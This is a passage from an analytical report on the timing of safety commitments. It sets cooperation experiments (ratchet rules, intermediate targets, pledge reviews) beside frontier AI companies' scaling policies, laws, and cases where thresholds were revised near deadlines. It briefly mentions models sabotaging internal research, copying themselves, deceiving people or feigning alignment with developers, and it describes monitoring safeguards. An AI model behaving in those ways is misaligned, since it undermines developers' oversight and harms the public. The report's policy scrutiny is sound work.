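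| | Payments may not fall | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

In every comparison, players with a ratchet started with much lower payments and raised them each round, while players without one started high and then paid less. In Gallier and Sturm's experiment, the increases fell far short of making up for the low start, and groups with a ratchet paid about 30% less in total. In the later experiment, the increases roughly made up for the low start.

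Selfishness alone does not explain the low starts. A selfish player would pay about 15 units per round with or without a ratchet, so the rule must have deterred people who were otherwise willing to cooperate. Gallier and Sturm think these people feared exploitation, because a ratchet stops them from responding to free-riders in the usual way, by paying less next time. Players became more cautious with experience. Everyone played the five-round game five times. Under the rule that payments must rise, the average opening payment fell from about 32 units in the first game to 16 in the last, almost the selfish amount. Without a ratchet, it fell only from 58 to 49.

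These results are compatible with the real-time experiments of Kurzban and colleagues, where making payments final helped. Those payments were final only within a round, and no commitment carried over to the next. A ratchet between rounds also commits players to future payments before they know how others will behave.

By round 5 of the later experiment, however, groups with a ratchet were contributing considerably more than groups without one (35.6 units against 11.1 with one decision per round). A ratchet could therefore do better if the final rate of effort matters more than the total, or if the process lasts much longer than five rounds. But nobody has shown that contributions would keep rising, and they cannot rise forever when conditional cooperators are matching partners who contribute nothing.

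None of the ratchet experiments had a target. The ratchet rule might do less harm in a game with a target, because players who each start by contributing their fair share and never raise it will reach the target exactly. The rule would also make it much more expensive for a player to try to cover for a free-rider early on, since that player could not cut back later.

### Steps that everyone takes together

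A ratchet rule bases each player's minimum contribution on what that player gave before. If the minimum instead rises for everyone at once, a player who pays a lot today does not face a higher minimum than the others tomorrow.

Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, added a shared minimum to a public goods game with a ratchet. They based the minimum on what the least ambitious group member would accept. The ratchet alone was harmful, as in the experiment by Gallier and Sturm. The ratchet worked better with a binding minimum, but a non-binding minimum did not raise payments. Once some players paid less than the agreed minimum, even players who had cooperated at first responded by cutting back.

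*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives more support to raising demands gradually. In this experiment, groups played a weakest-link game, in which players gain only if every member pays a required amount. There is no group total to reach, and no member can cover for another. Some groups had to pay a high amount from the start, some started with a low amount that later jumped to the high one, and others moved from low to high in small steps. The groups that moved up in small steps coordinated best once the required amount was high.

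In a weakest-link game, a player who expects the others to pay does best to pay too, so the main obstacle is doubt about whether they will. Low stakes let a group build a record of success before it has much to lose. In the collective-risk dilemma, players are also tempted to let others pay, and success at low stakes does not remove that temptation. In the experiment by Milinski and Innocenti, for example, the steps were small and equal for everyone, but free-riders could meet them at other people's expense.

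### More chances to pay

The largest gain in any of these experiments came from letting players decide more often. When Gallier and colleagues gave them five decisions per round instead of one, average payments roughly doubled, from 31.5 to 59.5 units without a ratchet and from 28.7 to 58.4 with one.

Without a ratchet, players began each round with fairly small payments, averaging 17.7 units, and were still adding 7.7 units at the fifth decision. This is close to the series of small instalments that Schelling recommended. Gallier and colleagues argue that paying this way let people build trust while risking little at a time. As evidence, they show that the typical gap between a player's payment and what the rest of the group paid was much smaller with five decisions per round than with one. In groups without a ratchet, the middle half of these gaps spanned about 6 units with five decisions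 and 35 with one.

That evidence is weaker than it appears. If players split the same payments into five equal parts, the gaps per decision would shrink from 35 units to 7 without any change in trust. People may also have felt they should give something each time they were prompted. Since they could add to a round's payment but not take money back, more prompts could then raise the total without increasing trust.

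The remedy may also be less useful to groups with a target, because players in the standard collective-risk dilemma already have ten chances to pay and to watch one another. Milinski and Innocenti think the difference between their result and that of Gallier and colleagues shows that frequent decisions help when players use them to signal reliability, and help less when the pressure comes from outside penalties. The comparison only suggests this, because the two games differ in many ways.

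### Pledges under review

Unlike a penalty, public judgment leaves the group's money intact. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested public judgment in a game with an uncertain target, played by 195 students in groups of five. The students began with non-binding proposals and pledges, as in the earlier games with poker chips, but this time they paid in two stages.

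Each player could pay in five chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen worth €1 each. The target was equally likely to be any number from 50 to 100 chips, and every member lost €20 if the group missed it. Within that range, an expensive chip returned only €0.45 to its buyer but €2.25 to the group, so selfish players again had no reason to buy one.

In three of the four versions, players graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) and saw the average grade each person received. Depending on the version, they did this before any payments, between the two stages, or after the second stage. The grades had no effect on anyone's earnings.

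Reviews raised players' targets and pledges more than their payments. Groups chose significantly higher target totals when the review came before or after the payments, and pledges were somewhat higher in all three versions with a review. Payments increased most when players knew that the others would grade them at the end. Those groups paid 19% more on average than groups without a review, and their average chance of a loss was 62% instead of 84%. This improvement would be valuable if real, but a difference in payments of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine.

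A review between the two stages, the version most like an intermediate target, did not significantly raise payments. Players took the review seriously enough to base their grades at that point on what people had paid so far rather than on what they had pledged. But a player with a bad grade would still lose money by paying more. Review might raise payments more in a game with a known target, where players are far more likely to keep their pledges.

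### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Did the game have a target? | Effect on timing | Effect on the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate target at half-time (2011 experiment) | Yes, €120 | Payments peaked in round 5, then fell | Little change in mixed groups; 3 of 9 poor groups succeeded instead of 0 of 8 |
| Four intermediate targets with penalties (Milinski and Innocenti) | Yes, £120 | Bursts before the penalty dates | About the same success as without them |
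| Early payments count for more (Wicker) | Yes, 90 units | Much higher payments in the first three rounds | 63% success instead of 53%, not a significant difference; higher earnings |
| Ratchet rule (Gallier and Sturm) | No | Low start, then a rise | Total payments about 30% lower |
| Ratchet rule (Gallier and colleagues) | No | Low start, then a rise | No significant difference |
| Shared minimum added to a ratchet (Alt and colleagues) | No | Payments could not fall | Better than the ratchet alone if binding, no gain if not |
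| Required payment that rises in small steps (Ye and colleagues) | No group total, but every member had to pay the required amount | Small payments first, by design | Better coordination at high stakes |
| Five decisions per round instead of one (Gallier and colleagues) | No | Smaller first payments, with more added later in the round | Payments nearly doubled |
| Review of pledges and payments (Barrett and Dannenberg) | Yes, but unknown (50 to 100 chips) | Higher pledges before payment began | No significant rise in payments |

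## What AI companies' written commitments say about timing

Researchers set the deadlines, targets and penalties in the experiments, but AI companies set their own. A company that makes an if-then commitment decides how often to test its models and what result counts as reaching a capability threshold. It also decides whether safeguards are due before further training, before its own staff use the model, or only before release. These choices determine how much the company can delay. Readers can't tell from the published texts alone whether companies did what they promised.

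Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the framework's most dangerous levels.

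### How often companies test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most of the policies name capability thresholds against which the companies compare test results. In the March 2025 edition, METR found that companies typically planned to test during training, before release and after release. A company can follow such a plan and still let many months pass between tests.

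Anthropic used to give specific numbers for when it would test its models. Its first policy, from September 2023, called for new tests whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute measures progress from both more computing power and better algorithms. The tests were also meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold.

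Such a fixed margin gives less time the faster AI advances. Anthropic illustrates a normal pace with ninefold growth in effective compute per year. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If a company tests every three months, its model could fall just short of the warning level at one test, and the company would find out at the next that the model had passed it, about seven months before the threshold. If progress were twice as fast, the margin would last only five months, and the same company could have less than two months' warning.

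Anthropic has since replaced both numbers. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than well. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that one round of tests had finished three days late, and that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, since nobody could predict such margins with confidence. The 2024 policy replaced that margin with a requirement to show that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold.

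Anthropic's current policy sets a schedule for reports instead of tests. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. It must also produce an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, the analysis is due within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model poses such risks, but the policy sets no deadline for that decision. Staff may therefore use a model for some time before the public learns about its risks.

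OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began by setting numeric intervals for testing. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties testing to events instead, covering every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and internal AI agents that are a substantial advance on earlier ones. Google DeepMind now promises protocols to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle".

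There were good reasons to drop numerical testing intervals, since a rushed test can miss an ability that a careful one would find. But an interval tied to effective compute shortens automatically when progress speeds up, and outsiders can tell when a company has missed a fixed date. Showing that a company has failed to test "regularly" or "sufficiently" is much harder.

### What counts as reaching a threshold

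Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. The doubling counts if Anthropic can "observe or expect" it, so the threshold can be met before the doubling happens.

Those words provide a safety margin because Anthropic does not have to wait until it has measured the faster progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A document dated the day before stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this.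 A rule that counted only observed abilities would probably not have taken effect yet.

Even so, the commitment may have been triggered late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. July 15 was almost four months before the filing.

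Anthropic also revised the definition in July 2026, clarifying that the threshold is not met if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be while overall progress stays constant or slows. It argues that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to turn into a workable test.

OpenAI's framework has a similar threshold, with two signs. The early sign is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The late sign is several months in which each generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A developer that waited for the late sign would act several months after the acceleration began.

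OpenAI chooses "indicator" scores for its routine tests in advance. A model that reaches one may have crossed the capability threshold, and an internal safety group then decides whether it has or whether to investigate further. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, explicitly tied its safety margin to the timing of tests. Its "alert thresholds" were set to go off if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. A company that follows this rule has to set its alerts lower if it tests less often.

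After an alert, Google DeepMind was to assess how close the model was to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which might include pausing release or further development. The alert did not automatically require any particular safeguard.

Many results are ambiguous, and a policy that requires proof of danger would allow a company to wait until the ambiguity clears. Two companies have made some duties apply before then. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than that one, because ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research was becoming harder and more subjective. The reports were due whether or not a model had crossed the threshold.

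OpenAI did something similar for computer security in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the highest level in the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the stricter rules that followed, which applied because Astra *might* have reached that level.

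None of this is a full set of graduated triggers. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would require less demanding safeguards, but it has not committed to any. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework adds "tracked capability levels" to its critical capability levels. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

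### When safeguards are due

OpenAI's framework has the clearest deadlines. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, in computer security, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

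A safeguard due before release gives a company a reason to prepare early, because any delay to the safeguard also delays the product. Players in the collective-risk dilemma have no such reason to contribute early. But a deadline tied to release does not protect against earlier events, such as the theft of a model's weights or harm from a model that only staff use.

The 2025 text did not specify the safeguards for Critical models. It required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them. This was very strict on paper, but OpenAI had no deadline for specifying the safeguards, so it could leave the work until a Critical model was close. The text was also vague about how much protection was required. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the text generally gives no level of assurance,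 which makes it a weak commitment.

The rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026 moved some safeguards earlier, into training. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in tests. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. These rules were not yet part of the framework, which OpenAI promised to "evolve" to include them.

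Google DeepMind says it aims to plan in advance so that it can reduce severe risks when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, required the company to review the safety case for any model that had reached a critical level before releasing it. For models that could speed up AI research, it extended the review to large-scale internal use, since such a model could do much of its work, and perhaps much of its harm, before release.

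Anthropic has taken a different approach since it rewrote its commitments in February 2026. For existing chemical and biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its current safeguards. For more dangerous capabilities, it lists its own plans alongside measures that every leading developer should take, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers. It does not promise to meet that industry-wide standard alone.

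Anthropic publishes dates for its own plans in a separate roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic finished on October 6, almost three months early. With a calendar date, nobody needs to detect a capability before work starts, but the date may come too late if AI advances faster than expected.

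These dates are also not binding. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments", although it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. All twelve companies in METR's comparison have provisions for updating their policies. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and it issued five versions between late February and early July 2026.

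### Clauses that depend on rivals

All three developers have at some point written the worry about less careful rivals into their policies, in different ways.

OpenAI may relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the risks have really changed. The company must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions.

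In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic instead lists the situations in which it *must* delay. They concern models that cross its threshold for automated research:

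- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their protection.

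That leaves out the case where a close rival has weak safeguards, when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to. If it goes ahead partly because others are creating similar risks, it must publish an analysis of the competition, and its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the Risk Report.

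The clauses resemble the conditional cooperators in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, which contributed only if another player had contributed first. OpenAI starts with its safeguards in place and may reduce them after a rival's release. Anthropic is obliged to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic's rule is more likely to leave everyone waiting, because two companies that followed it, with neither clearly ahead, might each wait for proof of the other's safeguards. But it gives each company a reason to make its own safeguards easy for others to check.

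Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's earlier policies also warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Those policies were therefore less binding than they sounded.

| Policy | Trigger | Safety margin | When safeguards are due | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Capability thresholds, such as AI progress at double speed because of automated research | Expected doubling counts as well as observed; no fixed distance | Existing weapons safeguards: now. Roadmap goals: by calendar dates | Industry-wide measures do not bind Anthropic alone; it owes a delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
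| OpenAI, version 2, with the rules of August 2026 | High or Critical capability | Indicator scores prompt a closer look; stricter rules for a model that may be Critical | High: before release. Critical: during development too | OpenAI may relax its requirements after a rival's high-risk release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical capability levels | Alert thresholds in version 2.0; tracked capability levels since version 3.1 | When a model attains the level, under plans made in advance | Internal judgment; under version 2.0, adoption could depend on other companies |

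### What the laws require

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that policies like these became a foundation for regulation. Lawmakers adopted the idea of a published framework more readily than that of a fixed deadline.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds, how it assesses them, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not set the level of danger at which a given safeguard is due, or a deadline for putting it in place. It does impose a penalty of up to $1 million on a company that breaks its own framework.

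This makes a company's own deadlines enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Players under a ratchet rule responded to a similar pressure by opening with low payments. Companies seem to keep their legal promises apart from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework still includes practices that go beyond the law. This separation may make companies more willing to set ambitious goals in public, but it may also mean that regulators can enforce a promise about timing only if it is in the legal document.

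New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, takes the same approach. It requires large developers to publish a framework and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have set a real due date by barring developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban.

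The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to specifying when safeguards are due. Companies sign it voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. If they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. They must also include a safety margin and choose points during a model's development and use at which to run additional, lighter tests. In addition, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. This estimate resembles the forecasts that Karnofsky suggested for safeguards with a long lead time.

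But the code lets each company define its own levels of risk and decide what is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out the company's own tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories therefore have considerable freedom to choose the thresholds, though they must have safeguards ready before crossing them.

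## What companies did as deadlines and capability thresholds came near

Only a few deadlines and capability thresholds have come close enough to show whether AI companies get their safeguards ready in time. Anthropic accounts for most of these cases, partly because it keeps a public log of changes to its policy. Some safeguards were in place before anyone had shown that a model needed them. But Anthropic also changed several thresholds and promises shortly before they would have applied.

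### The Seoul promise to publish safety policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would name the thresholds at which it considered a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep risks below those thresholds. The details were due before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. The UK Government's official record, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained new names as late as February 7, 2025, a few days before the Paris summit.

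Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their policies early, since METR was already comparing them in August 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the summit. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published the policy they promised.

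Some of the published policies also left out things the companies had promised. METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, and no conditions for halting development in the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. A company could define an intolerable risk without naming a capability, but the lack of conditions for halting development seems harder to reconcile with a promise not to develop models whose risks the company cannot contain.

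Writing a policy costs much less than building safeguards, and most of the signatories had almost nine months to do it. It is encouraging that the twelve that published include most of the leading American developers. But if at least 40% of signatories missed such an easy deadline, promises to build expensive safeguards on time deserve some scepticism.

### Anthropic's weapons safeguards

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, had to be in place once a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

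Anthropic started work well before a model reached that threshold. In October 2024 it published an outline of the planned safeguards and said its teams were already building some of them. Its next major model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need them, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests had shown a need. It wanted to be ready before the requirement applied, and it expected to need time to find and fix faults. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the new safeguards while still testing whether the model required them.

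Anthropic called this a precaution, but its policy left it little choice. If the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply the required safeguards. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve such uncertainty, but says these studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

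The safeguards were incomplete at first. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. They initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* also describes more than 100 security measures, including preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are very large files, so these limits would make them slow to steal.

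So the safeguards against misuse were ready at release, at least seven months after work on them began. It is less clear whether the security was ready, because Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days before the release. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The version of May 14, 2025 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access.

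Anthropic argued that these insiders made little difference to these risks. It said that amateurs seeking a weapon were more likely to get help by bypassing the classifiers than from stolen weights, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. For automated research, its main worry was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not depend on theft. Critics replied that the new definition might cover a large share of technical staff, and that outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. They also pointed out that the third-level standard had to be strong enough for every model up to the next threshold, including models far more attractive to steal than Opus 4.

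Karnofsky, writing as an insider in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some people at Anthropic had believed the goal was to stop even technical staff with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others had always understood the goal to be less demanding, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that one. No published evidence settles which reading was correct. If it was the stricter one, the security would probably have been late had Anthropic not changed the standard; otherwise, the company merely wrote down what it had meant.

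Anthropic had also dropped a related promise. According to Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), the company said in 2023 that it would define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. This included setting "warning sign" tests for the next dangerous abilities before training a third-level model. When Opus 4 came out, the policy described those abilities in general terms but did not include the tests. Anthropic's change log shows that it gave up the commitment on March 31, 2025, about seven weeks before the release. Anthropic explained there that keeping it would have added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. The company did check Opus 4 against the fourth level and concluded that it did not need those protections, so the lapse had little immediate effect, but preparation for the next threshold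 began later than promised.

### OpenAI's decision on biology

OpenAI took a similar precaution in biology. Its "High" threshold covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. METR notes that OpenAI had described versions of its deep research model, tested without safeguards, as "on the cusp" of this ability. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as a High model, which meant safeguards had to be in place before launch, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the threshold.

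The two companies had different policies but acted within about two months of each other, so shared circumstances may have influenced their choices more than the wording of either policy. Models were passing the easy tests of biological knowledge, and the safeguards were affordable. Anthropic says it could put its third-level safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. Biology is therefore a favourable case, and it is weak evidence of what companies will do when a safeguard would delay their progress by months.

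### Automated research and cyberattack

Anthropic's thresholds for automated research changed more as its models approached them. From March 2025 the company had two. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached that threshold, the company would have to make an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and had reduced them to an acceptable level. The higher threshold was the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress.

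On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but again warned that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later it published a new policy that dropped the lower threshold. GovAI explains that the policy kept only the old higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and that Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case.

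The old rule would have required Anthropic to make the affirmative case as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold. By the company's own account, that might have happened soon. The sabotage risk reports it had already begun to publish on its strongest models serve some of the same purpose, but the change still removed a lower trigger shortly before it might have applied.

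In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the remaining threshold meant a doubling of overall progress in AI, not of researchers' productivity. Progress also depends on computing power, so productivity would probably double first, and the threshold would take effect later under the clarified reading. Anthropic says the change did not significantly alter the policy. After a further clarification in July, the company told investors in November that it had met the threshold. By then it had made some of the planned preparations, including launching its experimental security projects by early April and completing its system for attacking its own safeguards in October.

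OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring rules only in August 2026, when the Critical threshold for cyberattack was already close, although its 2025 framework had named that threshold more than a year earlier. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattack. Its 2025 policy listed cyberattack as an ability that needed study and might later get a threshold, and GovAI points out that the 2026 policy removed cyberattack without explanation.

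### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The new policy, published on February 24, 2026, also ended Anthropic's commitment to stop work if it could not make a model safe enough. The main changes were:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Use quicker measures that protect equally well; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise publish an assessment of the risks and benefits |
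| If a rival is less careful | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic does not promise to meet the stricter standards alone |
| Protection against theft by states, once AI progress doubles in speed | Required | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing weapons safeguards | Required | Still required |

Anthropic's old commitment always had an exception based on rivals' behavior, and GovAI traces how that exception grew. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it applied whenever another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic starts with looser requirements and tightens them if rivals are careful or if it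 has a clear lead, whereas it used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were careless.

Anthropic's main reason was that one company's pause would not make the world safer if others carried on, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It added that governments had moved slowly and that tests had been far more ambiguous than it expected, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. It also doubted that it could meet the higher requirements alone, citing a study by the research organisation RAND which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

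Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a different argument, that the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which he says would hurt the company badly and benefit the public little. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. A severe penalty for crossing a threshold gives a company a reason to avoid concluding that it has crossed one. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but it is significant that someone in his position worried about this.

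Karnofsky also describes how preparation for the fourth level of safeguards stalled. The third-level safeguards had been hard to build but achievable, and work on them had been urgent and focused. Work on the fourth level lacked that urgency because its goals seemed "daunting and abstract". The company could either try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. This is the clearest description from inside a company of the kind of delay that interests researchers who study these games. The cause he describes is closer to discouragement than to free-riding, and resembles what happens when players stop contributing because they think the target is out of reach.

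Karnofsky's remedy is to set goals that are ambitious but achievable. He cites the protection against jailbreaks, which he believes Anthropic would not have achieved without something like the old policy. That work needed cooperation from many busy teams, including those that ran the production systems, dealt with customers' complaints and worked with partners that sold access to the models. A public goal backed by the leadership made that cooperation easier to get. But Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He also worries that the focus on protecting weights drew attention away from routine security improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

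GovAI's reviewers at first disliked the new policy but later came to view it more favourably. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a published admission of high risk will cause less alarm than a pause would have. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new public reports. But they had already doubted Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They suggest Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised the company over the decision.

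Anthropic's 2026 policy is also hard to reconcile with the promise it made in Seoul. Anthropic and the other signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The policy allows Anthropic to go ahead in some cases while acknowledging that the risk is high. Karnofsky wrote in February that the company had not yet done so.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required security against theft by states if the speed of AI progress was projected to double. In November 2026, less than nine months after turning that requirement into a recommendation, Anthropic told investors that it had met a very similar threshold. It might not have paused even under the old policy, since it could have used the exception for cases where rivals were careless. But to avoid pausing, it would have had to invoke that exception publicly, which it did not have to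 do under the new policy.

### Warnings that passed without a halt

Some critics respond to these changes by arguing for "retroactive" commitments. They ask what a sensible person would have written in 2020, before anyone had a product to protect. That person might have promised to halt development if AI systems deceived people or pretended to share their developers' goals. The critics say that models have now done these things, or come close enough to leave doubt, and that companies should act as if they had made the promise. They want companies to pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. In their view, a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if the evidence is ambiguous.

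The argument addresses a real weakness in letting a company redefine its thresholds as it approaches them, which is that each change may look reasonable even though together they keep any threshold from having much effect. A company cannot revise an imagined past promise in this way. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted that doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold was enough to require safeguards, but neither accepted that it was enough to require a halt.

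One reply is that the earlier promises might have been wrong. For example, Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic made this ability a checkpoint that required only more tests and faster preparation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that the abilities it had listed did not require third-level safeguards. If Anthropic was right, halting at that point would have been costly and unnecessary.

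Others argue that an early pause would have done little good even if it had been politically possible, because the models of 2023 posed little risk of catastrophe and a pause then would have kept researchers from studying more capable systems and learning how to make them safe. People who expect an early pause to make later ones easier would disagree.

Hindsight is also a problem, because people who now imagine what they would have written in 2020 know which warnings came true and are likely to choose those. Published policies are a better guide because they record what companies thought decisive at the time. The policies support part of the critics' case, since Anthropic weakened or removed several triggers, but none promised to stop all AI development at the first sign of deception.

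### Telling delay from a change of mind

A company may revise a promise because it has learned something or because it is putting off the burden of keeping it. The timing of the change and whether the reason for it was new can help distinguish the two.

| Case | When the safeguards came | Changes to the promise or threshold |
|---|---|---|
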